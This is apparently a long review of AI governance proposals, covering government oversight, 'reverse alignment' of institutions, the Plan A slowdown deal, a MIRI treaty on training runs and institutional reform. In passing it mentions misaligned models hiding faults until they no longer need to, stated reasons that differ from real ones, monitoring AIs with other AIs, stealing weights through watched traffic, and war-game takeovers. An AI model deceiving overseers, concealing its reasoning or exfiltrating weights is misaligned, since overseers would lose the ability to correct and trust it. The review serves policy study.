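A government that can regulate AI competently can also deliberately misuse that ability. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock do not propose wider emergency powers, even though the worst scenarios call for such fast action. Reporting and testing mostly give officials knowledge, which is harder to abuse than the power to shut a company down. Winter and Bullock would also forbid officials to use AI that will carry out illegal orders.

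Winter and Bullock's other safeguard is oversight by Congress and the White House, but White House oversight is no protection when the administration itself is abusing its power. Their own example is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to accept certain military uses of its models. They think the government was abusing powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime emergencies.

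The systems needed for a halt would be more dangerous than anything Winter and Bullock propose. A chip register would show a government where its critics do their computing, and some of the devices that monitor chips could also switch them off. Baker and colleagues would monitor only very large sites and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Barnett and Scher want many countries to share control of the Off Switch. These protections are sensible, but they would slow the response to an emergency, and any party with a veto could block that response.

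### Do companies set the terms in the meantime?

If governments hold back from strict rules, companies' own practices tend to become the standard. New state laws in California and New York require AI companies to publish safety plans much like those they already wrote voluntarily. Winter and Bullock consider these laws a sensible start. But Baker and colleagues report that some companies have fallen short of promises to invest in safety and have published safety frameworks that contain no commitments. They also cite reporting that lobbyists dissuaded Congress from regulating by arguing that strict rules would let China overtake America. Companies will still be able to make that argument when strict rules are needed, and they will have more money to spend on lobbying.

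Winter and Bullock agree that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, because an industry group can't force a reckless member to obey. They also give a fair answer to people who want a treaty or a ban and would otherwise refuse to help. In 2026, they argue, neither had a realistic chance of becoming law soon, so these people lose nothing by supporting preparation first.

The case for early governance research doesn't deal with options that disappear while governments wait. Winter and Bullock accept that a government loses control of a model once a foreign state has stolen its weights, so they want better security now. A government also loses control when a company publishes the weights itself. Barnett and Scher ask how far powerful models could spread before an Off Switch became impossible, and nobody has a good answer. If that point could be close, preserving the option of an Off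 Switch would require at least one strict rule now, on the release of the most capable models.

Conditional rules are a partial solution, and Winter and Bullock include them among their flexible tools. A legislature could decide today what companies must do once a model shows a specified dangerous ability, while less money is at stake. Companies would then have good reason to argue that the ability hadn't appeared yet, so the rule would depend on government testers who could check for themselves.

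## The case for preparing society

Governance researchers design most of their rules for the people who build AI. These rules would do little to help a court that received ten times its usual number of lawsuits because anyone could get an AI to draft one. Even if each AI did what its user wanted and each lawsuit were reasonable, the court couldn't hear them all.

In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White (2026) use the term "reverse alignment" for redesigning institutions, laws, norms and skills so that people can use AI safely and share its benefits widely. The name reverses the usual sense of alignment, which is fitting AI to people's goals. Twenty-three people from research, industry, government and civil society contributed to the essay.

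E. Glen Weyl and Chris White work at Microsoft Research, and James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, is also a researcher at Google. People with ties to large AI companies have some interest in saying that the problem lies in society rather than in the product. But in the essay, Weyl, White and Evans also ask AI companies to pay the people whose work the companies train on.

The coalition's complaint is partly about money. RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026), an announcement of a discussion among its members, contrasts the billions spent on alignment with "almost nothing" for preparing institutions. That is true only of spending specifically on AI, since governments already spend enormous sums on schools, courts and job training. Some of the work could therefore be done by changing how existing institutions use their budgets.

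Weyl and colleagues expect three kinds of failure if nobody does this work:

- Productivity without prosperity. Firms reorganise work faster than people can retrain or move, so output grows while many workers are no better off.
- Execution without verification. AI makes text, images and code very cheap, but people still have to check them, so decisions become easier to make than to justify.
- Capacity without constraint. AI makes governments and large organisations more capable and also makes it cheaper to watch people, so power moves to the centre unless rights of appeal keep up.

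To prevent them, the essay proposes twelve "sociotechnical grand challenges", which are large coordinated investments in people and institutions. The twelve range from privacy to scientific publishing, and some are much closer to a working solution than others. Forethought has its own, broader list of challenges.

### Proving that someone is a person

Banks, benefit offices and websites rely on documents, faces and voices that AI can now fake cheaply. One person could flood a public consultation with 10,000 convincing citizens. Weyl and colleagues want people to have "personhood credentials", which prove that the holder is a unique human being without revealing who it is. A typical design would work like this:

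1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that you are a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It then signs a secret number stored on your phone, without seeing the number.
2. When you join a website, your phone combines the secret with the site's name to make a code. You would get the same code if you tried to join again, so you can't open a second account.
3. A different website gets a different code, and the two sites can't work out that both belong to you.
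4. Your phone gives the site a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows the code came from a properly signed secret without revealing the secret.

The same method can prove a single fact about someone, such as their age or nationality. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two most capable models. The company disabled both models for every customer within hours, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign.

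The cryptography behind these credentials already works, and some social media sites use it to check ages. Issuing the credentials is harder. India's Aadhaar system gave biometric identities to more than 1.3 billion people and helped hundreds of millions get financial services. But when it failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions. At that scale, a failure rate of 0.1% would affect 1.3 million people. Any government could also use a central store of fingerprints for surveillance.

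Weyl and colleagues would rely more on social ties. For example, a newcomer could join a system if two trusted members vouched for them. But two dishonest members could admit a fake person, who could then help admit more. If each member may vouch three times, every fake uses two vouches and brings three new ones, so the supply never runs out. If each member may vouch only once, two dishonest members can admit just one fake, but an honest network can never grow to more than double its original size. A working system would need other defences, such as penalties for vouching for a fake. The essay cites no nationwide trial of such a system.

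A credential also cannot show that its owner, rather than an AI, is typing. Credentials would still limit a propaganda campaign to the number of accounts it could rent from real people, which is a large improvement on no limit.

### Checks on automated government

Investigating someone takes time, so officials have to choose their cases. Weyl and colleagues point out that this protects people by screening out many of the weakest and most vindictive cases. If a tax agency can investigate 1,000 people a year and AI cuts the cost of each case by 99%, the agency can investigate 100,000 for the same money, which is enough to include every prominent critic of the government.

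They propose giving the other branches of government, and the public, similar tools:

- a permanent record of every government decision made with AI's help, so that legislators and the public can examine it
- AI that helps courts sort their cases, under human supervision
- free legal AI that lets ordinary people contest a decision as quickly and cheaply as the government made it
- technical staff for legislatures, which in America would repair some of the damage from 1995, when Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment.

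Some of these measures would work against each other. If 5% of the people under investigation went to court, the tax agency's expansion would raise the number of cases from 50 to 5,000. Free legal AI would raise it further. Judges could read only a small share of the filings, so the AI that sorted them would strongly influence who got a hearing. Whoever chose and maintained that AI would have to be independent of the agencies being challenged in court.

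The records have a different weakness, which is that an AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Reverse alignment depends on ordinary alignment here, so it couldn't replace it. A legislature could still learn a lot from a small trial. It could require full records for a single benefits programme, then count the wrong decisions that auditors found and ordinary appeals had missed.

### Support for displaced workers

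America's unemployment system was designed for mass layoffs, in which one employer dismisses many people on a known date. AI is more likely to take over a few tasks at a time in thousands of workplaces. AI companies can see this happening in the requests people send to their models, but employment offices can't.

Weyl and colleagues therefore want the companies to share data on how work is changing, so that local colleges can adjust their courses almost as the changes happen. Workers would have digital credentials for particular skills, which would be valid in every state and which employers could understand without relying on a degree. It is unclear whether employers would trust these credentials, and workers would also need jobs to move into.

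Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, explain when AI will increase or reduce employment in an industry. The number of workers an industry needs is the amount it sells divided by the amount each worker produces. If AI doubles output per worker and lower prices lead customers to buy three times as much, employment rises by half. If they buy only 20% more, it falls by 40%. Programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet America had 11 times as many of them in 2020 as in 1970. Farming also became more productive, but it lost about three quarters of its jobs between 1940 and 2020 because people can only eat so much.

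In all these cases, people did the extra work. If AI can do that work too, higher sales may not create any jobs. Retraining would also have to keep up with improvements in the models. If the length of the tasks they can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold during a two-year college course.

The proposal would help most if AI changes which jobs exist, and least if it leaves too few of them. If there were too few jobs, workers would need something closer to income support, but they would have less power to demand it because their labor would no longer be needed.

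### Who would do the work

Weyl and colleagues describe reverse alignment as a portfolio of bets and explicitly not as a single project. A public mission could pay for much of it, but a central office could hardly redesign courts, colleges and online platforms on its own. Weyl and colleagues want coalitions that start small, show results and then attract more members. *Repurposing Grand Challenges in Tumultuous Times*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, supports this approach with a study of earlier grand-challenge projects, whose success depended less on who paid than on how well the participants worked together.

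Staff exchanges are one way to get people to work together. Technologists would spend time in government, civil servants in research labs, and public-interest advocates at platform companies. The US has rotated experts between government and research institutions for decades, and the UK's AI Security Institute does something similar.

Another tool is the advance market commitment, a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. Governments might promise $10 each for the first 20 million skill credentials that met a published standard. A company could then invest without worrying that nobody would buy the result, and if every company failed, taxpayers would owe nothing. Operation Warp Speed used such promises for Covid-19 vaccines.

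The vaccine effort benefited from established ways to test a vaccine. Weyl and colleagues have in mind products that a government could also test, such as a credential that employers in fifty states can read or a computing system that keeps data private. It would be much harder to specify a fairer court or a better-informed public in a purchase contract.

The essay cites the "smart city" plans of just over a decade ago as a warning. Officials, technologists and planners formed coalitions to run cities through integrated digital systems, but most of the plans struggled. Experts from different fields often found that they disagreed about what problem they were solving and what would count as success. Some had also committed to promoting a vision, which made it harder to learn from what went wrong.

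Reverse alignment could easily end the same way, since the essay doesn't set a budget or an order of priority for its twelve challenges, or a test for when one is finished. *Reverse alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more favourable, arguing that working on the building blocks of society makes the programme hard to get right but potentially far more valuable.

### The genome project's 5%

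The Human Genome Project is a good precedent for including this kind of research in a large scientific mission. James Watson, the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health, announced in 1988 that part of its budget would pay for studying its effects on society. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral thinks the project is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons are.

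The share began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. By late 1999 the health institutes had spent more than $58 million on the programme, and the Energy Department another $18.2 million. The programme continued after the project ended, and NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) reports a set-aside of $23.53 million in fiscal 2023.

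Five percent of an AI mission's budget of $130 billion a year would be $6.5 billion, roughly 275 times as much. At first, there aren't nearly enough researchers to spend that much money well.

Dolan and colleagues credit the programme with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind a Supreme Court ruling that limited gene patents. It also improved consent forms and rules for sharing data. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, describe a more direct success. In 1995 the project was about to base most of the first human genome on one person's DNA. The scientists saw no serious problem, since the sample carried no name. People in the social programme objected that the donor and their relatives could face discrimination if anyone identified the donor. The project then recruited more donors and got proper consent.

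But the programme had little influence on policy. Hanna (1995), a policy consultant, called it a possible "missed opportunity" because it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. Its researchers published in academic journals that few officials read. In 1991 its working group asked the federal employment regulator for three changes to protect workers from genetic discrimination, and the regulator adopted none of them.

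Watson may have wanted the working group to be ineffective. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later led it, said she heard him say he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes a milder remark of his: "It kept us from being attacked". Andrews resigned in 1996, accusing the project's leaders of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. By 1997 the group no longer existed.

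The most useful disagreement between critics and defenders is about research on cystic fibrosis testing. In 1991 the programme invited proposals to study how doctors should offer people a test for the gene. Hanna thought the results would come too late to matter much, since Congress's researchers had published a report on the subject by August 1992. Boyer and McEwen reply that the studies were the basis for a national conference in 1997 and then for the guidelines of two medical associations. So the work was more useful than Hanna expected, but the conference came six years after the call for proposals, and the discrimination law came 18 years after the programme began.

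The defenders also have a stake in the answer. Boyer and McEwen directed the programme, and Dolan works at a centre that it funds.

An AI mission could follow the genome programme in reserving 5% of its budget for studying social effects. It could improve on that model by putting the social programme under an independent body and requiring agencies to answer its recommendations publicly within, say, 90 days. It would also have to let the programme question the mission itself. Boyer and McEwen note that the genome programme's first list of issues left out whether the project deserved so much money. The equivalent question for AI is whether to build the most capable systems, and a mission set up to build them would be tempted to leave that out too.

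### What happened when programmers got AI

Software is a good place to look for a gap between what AI can do and what people get out of it, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

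| What they counted | Amount after adopting all three, as a multiple of the amount without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases, meaning packaged versions of the software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps didn't rise. Either many of the apps were poor or people need time to find the good ones, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

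Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In their model, that puts a ceiling on the gain at the next stage even if AI writes unlimited code:

maximum gain = (1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ is the percentage by which output at the next stage rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, the ceiling is 1.26, so infinite code would raise output by just 26% unless people put in more effort or AI took over some of the reviewing.

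Because the researchers couldn't assign the tools at random, they matched each adopter with a similar developer who never adopted the tool, and used that developer's activity from exactly a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year might have included people who were quietly using AI. Programmers also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so each match had to be active on the corresponding date. The researchers tested the method on coding tools that don't use AI. This makes a large effect of AI quite convincing, although adopters could still differ in unrecorded ways, such as being about to start a bigger project.

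The main data cover only public projects, so they miss most software that companies write for themselves. The developers in the study adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and newer agents may already do more of the reviewing.

The finding offers limited support for the case for preparing society. It shows that finished output can lag far behind AI's speed at a single task, but not that workers are worse off or that the public should pay to close the gap. Software companies have a strong incentive to fix their own bottlenecks because they keep the profits. Courts and schools lack that incentive, and there is less evidence about them.

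### What schools know so far

At the end of June 2026, a collection kept by Stanford researchers held 1,686 papers on AI in education. In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) reported that only 52 of them gave strong evidence of cause and effect.

Most of those 52 are randomised trials, which assign the AI to students by chance. With enough students, the two groups differ in little else, so the AI probably caused any large difference in their results. The others are quasi-experiments, which use an event that the researchers didn't control. In one, an American maths platform offered some problems as text and others as graphs, which were harder to enter into a chatbot. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and in supervised tests they did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. The students seem to have let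 the chatbot do their practice and learned less as a result.

Fifty-two of the 1,686 papers (3%) met the standard, but many of the others were descriptions or reviews that never set out to test cause and effect. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 were trials or quasi-experiments, and 32 of those met the standard. An AI did the first round of screening, so it may have excluded some good papers.

So far, AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand new material than when it produces their work, but neither use helps consistently. Some studies found that gains lasted between three days and a week. None shows whether they last for years, which is what a school system most needs to know. Only five of the student trials since the previous review took place in American schools, rather than in colleges or other countries.

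Some of this delay is unavoidable. Measuring how an AI tutor affects a six-year-old's reading at sixteen takes ten years, and by then the tutor will be long obsolete. But researchers can test ways of using AI that will outlast any one product, such as asking for an explanation before an answer. They are also getting faster. The previous review, in March, had only 20 strong studies.

### Wouldn't societies adapt anyway?

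Societies adapted to cars through a great deal of deliberate public work, though no one planned the whole change in advance. Cuéllar and colleagues describe how governments built roads with money from fuel taxes, put up traffic lights and licensed drivers. In 1970 the US created agencies that set standards for car safety and pollution. The safety agency arrived decades after cars had become common, and many people died in the meantime who might have lived under earlier rules.

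A better argument against planning is that planners would prepare for the wrong things. Cuéllar and colleagues quote a National Academies report on experts' "almost unblemished record of incorrectly forecasting" the long-run effects of new technology. Ten years ago, a programme for workers displaced by AI might well have concentrated on lorry drivers and ignored programmers. Cuéllar and colleagues add that new technologies usually take longer to spread than technologists predict. Some researchers go further and expect institutions to determine how quickly AI's effects arrive, which would leave more time to learn.

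This is a strong argument against detailed plans in all twelve areas, but a much weaker one against trials, better data and staff who can respond to surprises, because those are most valuable when nobody knows what is coming.

Priorities should also depend on whether people can undo a mistake. A school can drop a bad AI tutor the following year, but a government that turns cheap surveillance on its critics weakens the people who would have demanded a change. Checks on automated government should therefore come before most of the other eleven challenges.

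## The case for slowing AI first

Courts and schools need years to run trials, and legislatures need more years to act on the results. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre says people might adapt to advanced AI, "but only with much more time". Some researchers believe the same about alignment. They conclude that governments should slow AI down before relying on research, because no research programme could catch up with it at its present speed.

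In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, explains why AI development should be slowed first. Developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and restart some training runs with a different design. They can't count on learning quickly from their mistakes, because a misaligned model that understands its situation may hide the fault until it no longer needs to. A safe design may also take longer to train than an unsafe one.

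If a developer stops four times for six months each, it will finish two years after a rival that never stopped. A public mission could pay for all the research done during those stops, but it couldn't make the rival stop too.

Nobody knows how many pauses in AI development alignment would require. If alignment is as easy as building steam engines was, it may require few, and the companies' own methods might be enough. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it even in a decade.

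Aguirre sees four ways for an AI race to end: the racers stop, by agreement or because someone makes them; one wins and stops the others; they destroy each other's ability to race; or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects every ending except an agreed stop to bring a catastrophic war or put AI in charge. The AI Futures Project's plan would keep the racers to an agreement through the threat that they will destroy each other's computers.

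### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about Plan A, in which the US and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay it until 2040. The group recommends the plan, but its members put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

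The deal has four parts:

1. Countries ban intelligence explosions, so AI improves at something like its pace over the past two decades.
2. Companies publish nearly all their AI research as they do it.
3. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
4. The US and China can each destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal.

Publishing the research supports most of the other measures. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would train models only in research data centres that logged all activity. Outsiders could see almost everything in the logs, and could buy computing time in these centres to experiment on the newest models. Model weights would stay secret. Separate data centres would serve customers, whose conversations could stay private.

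Today's models reason in text that people can read, which makes them easier to monitor. But each company has a reason to develop designs whose reasoning nobody can read, because a rival might do so first and gain an advantage. Under Plan A, rivals would see such a design immediately and could copy it, so companies would have little reason to race to invent it. Companies that are behind could copy other advances too, which would make it harder for one firm or government to end up alone with the best AI.

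The research data centres would send out only about a megabyte of data a second, to make the weights hard to steal. Sending out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 12 days using the whole connection. But the public could also read the outgoing data, so a thief would have to hide the weights in it. If the weights made up 1% of the traffic, the theft would take about three years. The limit therefore helps mainly because people are watching the traffic, which forces a thief to use only a small part of the connection.

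Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes how the plan would use the extra years. In the mid-2030s, the US and China would stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres and have AIs from other companies and countries watch them. At first, people would use whatever alignment research they could safely get from the AIs, while trying to make them trustworthy enough to do more. Kokotajlo thinks a billion such AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. If they didn't, the pause could continue.

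### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A restrains algorithms but lets countries keep building chips, so anyone who broke the deal later would have far more compute to race with. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how much faster that race would be. Total compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The total speed-up would be

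5² = 25 times by 2033, and 5⁴ = 625 times by 2040.

An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033, and 14 hours in 2040.

This is why the plan includes what its designers call mutually assured compute destruction, in which the US and China would agree to make their new data centres easy to destroy. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the US. The US might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build in Canada, so that each could seize the other's with less risk of starting a world war. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect rivals to sabotage each other's projects without any agreement.

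Davidson doubts that either side would carry out its threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Under Plan A, a country that destroyed a cheat's data centres would expect to lose its own, so fear of retaliation would protect the cheat. The attacker would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy, or the cheat could soon rebuild.

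Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be high, because otherwise governments would use the threat in trade disputes. A government that expected to lose everything would still act, and if other countries weren't frightened enough to act, the danger would probably be smaller. This argument is reasonable if governments judge the danger correctly. But acting would cost more each year as the economy came to depend more on AI, and by 2040 governments might have only hours to decide. Kokotajlo himself thinks Plan A would most likely fail because regulators approved a dangerous AI.

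Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal broke down, nobody would have a stockpile of chips to race with. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that extra compute could make it possible to use safer, less efficient designs. Davidson's order still looks like the better starting point, because a government can decide to build data centres later much more easily than it can decide to destroy them.

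### A treaty to stop large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, would go further than Plan A and halt progress towards superintelligence. The US and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto its decisions. The main limits in the draft are:

| Activity | Rule |
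|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Training run above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Banned |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one cluster | Allowed only at monitored sites |
| Research that advances general AI or weakens the checks | Banned |
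| Ordinary use of existing models | Allowed |

The cluster limit fits the training limit well. 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They could pass 10²² in 18 days, though, so the cluster limit wouldn't prevent secret medium-sized runs. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

A country that wanted to cheat would first need chips. The coalition would track new chips, check how those at declared sites were being used, and search for hidden ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites.

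Forbidden research is harder to detect, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview them and protect those who reported violations. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs. The coalition would respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, its members could take stronger action to disrupt the project.

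The treaty might last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might want years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

The proposal dates from 2025 and is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model with this ability already exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models. Models already write most of the code at frontier companies, so a treaty signed now would probably need some of these more intrusive controls.

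The two plans differ on whether a treaty could last that long. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for only a few years. Plan A is therefore meant to finish within a decade or so, with AI doing much of the research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs would be trustworthy or controllable enough for that. Kokotajlo might prefer a shutdown if such deals could last for decades.

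### What research is worth during a race

Both plans need the alignment research that a safety mission would fund, and the treaty couldn't end without it. But their supporters expect less from research done during a race. A company that learns of a safer but slower design has a commercial reason to ignore it, and a safety method that works on one generation of models may fail when the way models work changes.

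Early research still has value, because regulators would need some of it on the first day of a slowdown to decide which models were safe enough to keep training. Gan's model also supports an early start.

Slowing AI also helps little unless researchers can use the extra time. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 role-playing exercises, roughly ten of which began with the US and China wanting something like Plan A. In about two of those ten, Kokotajlo recalls, the players restricted compute without making the research public. Few people could work with the AIs, and alignment made little progress for several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. Because the plan's designers ran the games, the results are more useful for finding weak points than for estimating probabilities.

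A mission to slow AI would also need public money and hardware engineers early on. Kokotajlo estimates that it would cost several billion dollars to develop and make the first monitoring equipment, including kits that let existing data centres serve customers but not train large models. The US and China could start without this equipment by switching the chips off and sending inspectors to check that they were cold, but they couldn't use the chips until the equipment was ready.

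Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies before it approaches China. The companies might have to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and training, which may take about half now. His rough guess is that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He thinks China would slow down too, because its companies copy so many American ideas. Scher and colleagues think a complete American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Both could be right, since copying helps a company catch up but not overtake.

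### Secret projects

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A country that hid the rest in one secret project would have too little compute for an intelligence explosion for more than a decade. The missing 1.5% of Epoch AI's count would be about 300,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about three months if they were as fast as H100s and worked together. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that far more chips will stay unexplained, although governments with legal powers and spies might find more of them than outside researchers could.

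Under Plan A, the open projects could keep improving to stay ahead of a secret project, which they couldn't do under a complete halt. But leaked algorithms would also help the secret project, and Plan A's designers guess that about 67% of new algorithms would leak.

Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in a few months with their much larger data centres. So anyone who fears secret projects should fear the present race even more. This is a good reason to prefer a deal to a race, but it doesn't show that the deal would be safe. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain.

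### When smaller training runs are enough

Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval, could match one of 10²⁴ after a little over four years. After ten years, 16 H100 chips could match the 10²⁴ run in under an hour.

The treaty bans research because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI. Without the ban, ordinary computers would eventually be enough, and Scher and colleagues don't think governments should monitor those. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

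Plan A would slow algorithmic progress but publish new algorithms, so critics worry that open research will find a method efficient enough to get around the limits on data centres. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that such sudden breakthroughs have been rare, but would worry more if Plan A put much more effort into finding them. The plan might do so unintentionally, because it would put vast numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment, and some of what they learned about how models work could make models more efficient.

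### The benefits lost through delay

The AI Futures Project tells people who want faster progress that Plan A would still be extremely fast. In its scenario, the economy grows by around 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone else lives well on a public dividend. This depends on AIs and robots multiplying as quickly as factories can make them, a forecast nobody can test yet. If growth were much lower, people would also lose less by delaying.

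The treaty's supporters would give up more, since they would do without even expert-level AI. People could still use existing models, and Kokotajlo thinks those alone could change the world about as much as the internet did.

By a rough estimate, a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save more people, on average, than an AI that prevented every death that year. One percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, while about 60 million die each year. But each further year of delay would probably reduce the risk by less. Alexander adds that delay leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that AI might help with, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and so favours waiting for decades at most.

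### The power needed for enforcement

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects that a small elite would decide what research was allowed under Plan A and limit the world's computers and robots. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan has no central planner. American and Chinese regulators would agree to ban the most dangerous research, but the public could see the evidence they used. This would make abuse easier to spot, although people who objected to a ban might have no way to overturn it.

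Fears of general surveillance are less justified, at least for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the rules would mainly cover specialised chips costing tens of thousands of dollars. Training a model across many ordinary computers works badly, and the largest successful attempt has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

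The treaty would interfere more with individuals, because governments would have to track researchers and their work. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse these powers, but think the present race is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers and shared control between countries. These would help against a government acting alone, but much less if the American and Chinese governments both wanted to silence the same critics.

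Plan A spreads power more widely but makes it less clear who would settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan makes all computing visible without giving governments a procedure for deciding what to allow. Kokotajlo expects countries to argue, bargain and threaten over each case, and hopes a more formal process will develop. If a Chinese company tested a new way for AIs to learn on the job and only the US thought it dangerous, American officials could protest or impose tariffs. If that failed, they would have to choose between letting the work continue and destroying the data centres.

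## The case for many institutions instead of one mission

Plan A, the treaty and most of the proposed missions concentrate on the data centres where companies train AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that more depends on what people do with the models afterwards. They wrote the essay in November to announce a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

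They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research. But they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations can change.

Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials. If it takes two years to find a drug and eight to test it, an AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight. Halving the testing time would cut it to six, without any AI. They want researchers to work on the trials, for example by asking what stops companies from doing more tests on computers.

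Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to sweep such obstacles aside. Kapoor and colleagues are surprised that this camp includes not only many AI executives but also some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down. The other treats today's professions and rules as fixed, and so resists self-driving cars, which Kapoor and colleagues say are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues value existing institutions as a source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform.

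They also expect powerful models to remain widely available. If so, alignment won't be enough, and society will also need resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover when something goes wrong. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### From normal technology to institutional reform

The argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, as opposed to something like a separate species. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. AI could therefore be normal in their sense and still change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

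The 2025 essay gives a reason to expect slow adoption of AI wherever mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. After failures like that, hospitals have good reason to test new tools slowly.

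Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI much more reliably than it prevents harm. Someone planning a cyberattack can use AI without the approval that a hospital requires before using it on patients. AI research may also avoid the usual delays, because an AI company can start using a better research tool almost immediately.

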